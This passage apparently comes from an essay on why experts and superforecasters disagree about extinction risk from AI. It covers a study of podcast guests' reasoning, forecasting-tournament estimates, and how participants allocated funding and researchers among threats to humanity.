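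Some evidence suggests that facts could reduce the disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and seldom over values or present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The tournament suggests that such disagreements can persist through months of discussion, but its participants had hardly any new evidence to discuss.

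Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues more modestly that disagreements in such a complicated policy debate are much harder to discuss without numbers. Two people who both call extinction "unlikely" may mean 10 per cent and one in a million. His argument seems right, and it holds even if neither number is accurate.

Some decisions may not require choosing between the estimates. The institute asked participants to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at less than half a per cent. After the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the threats.
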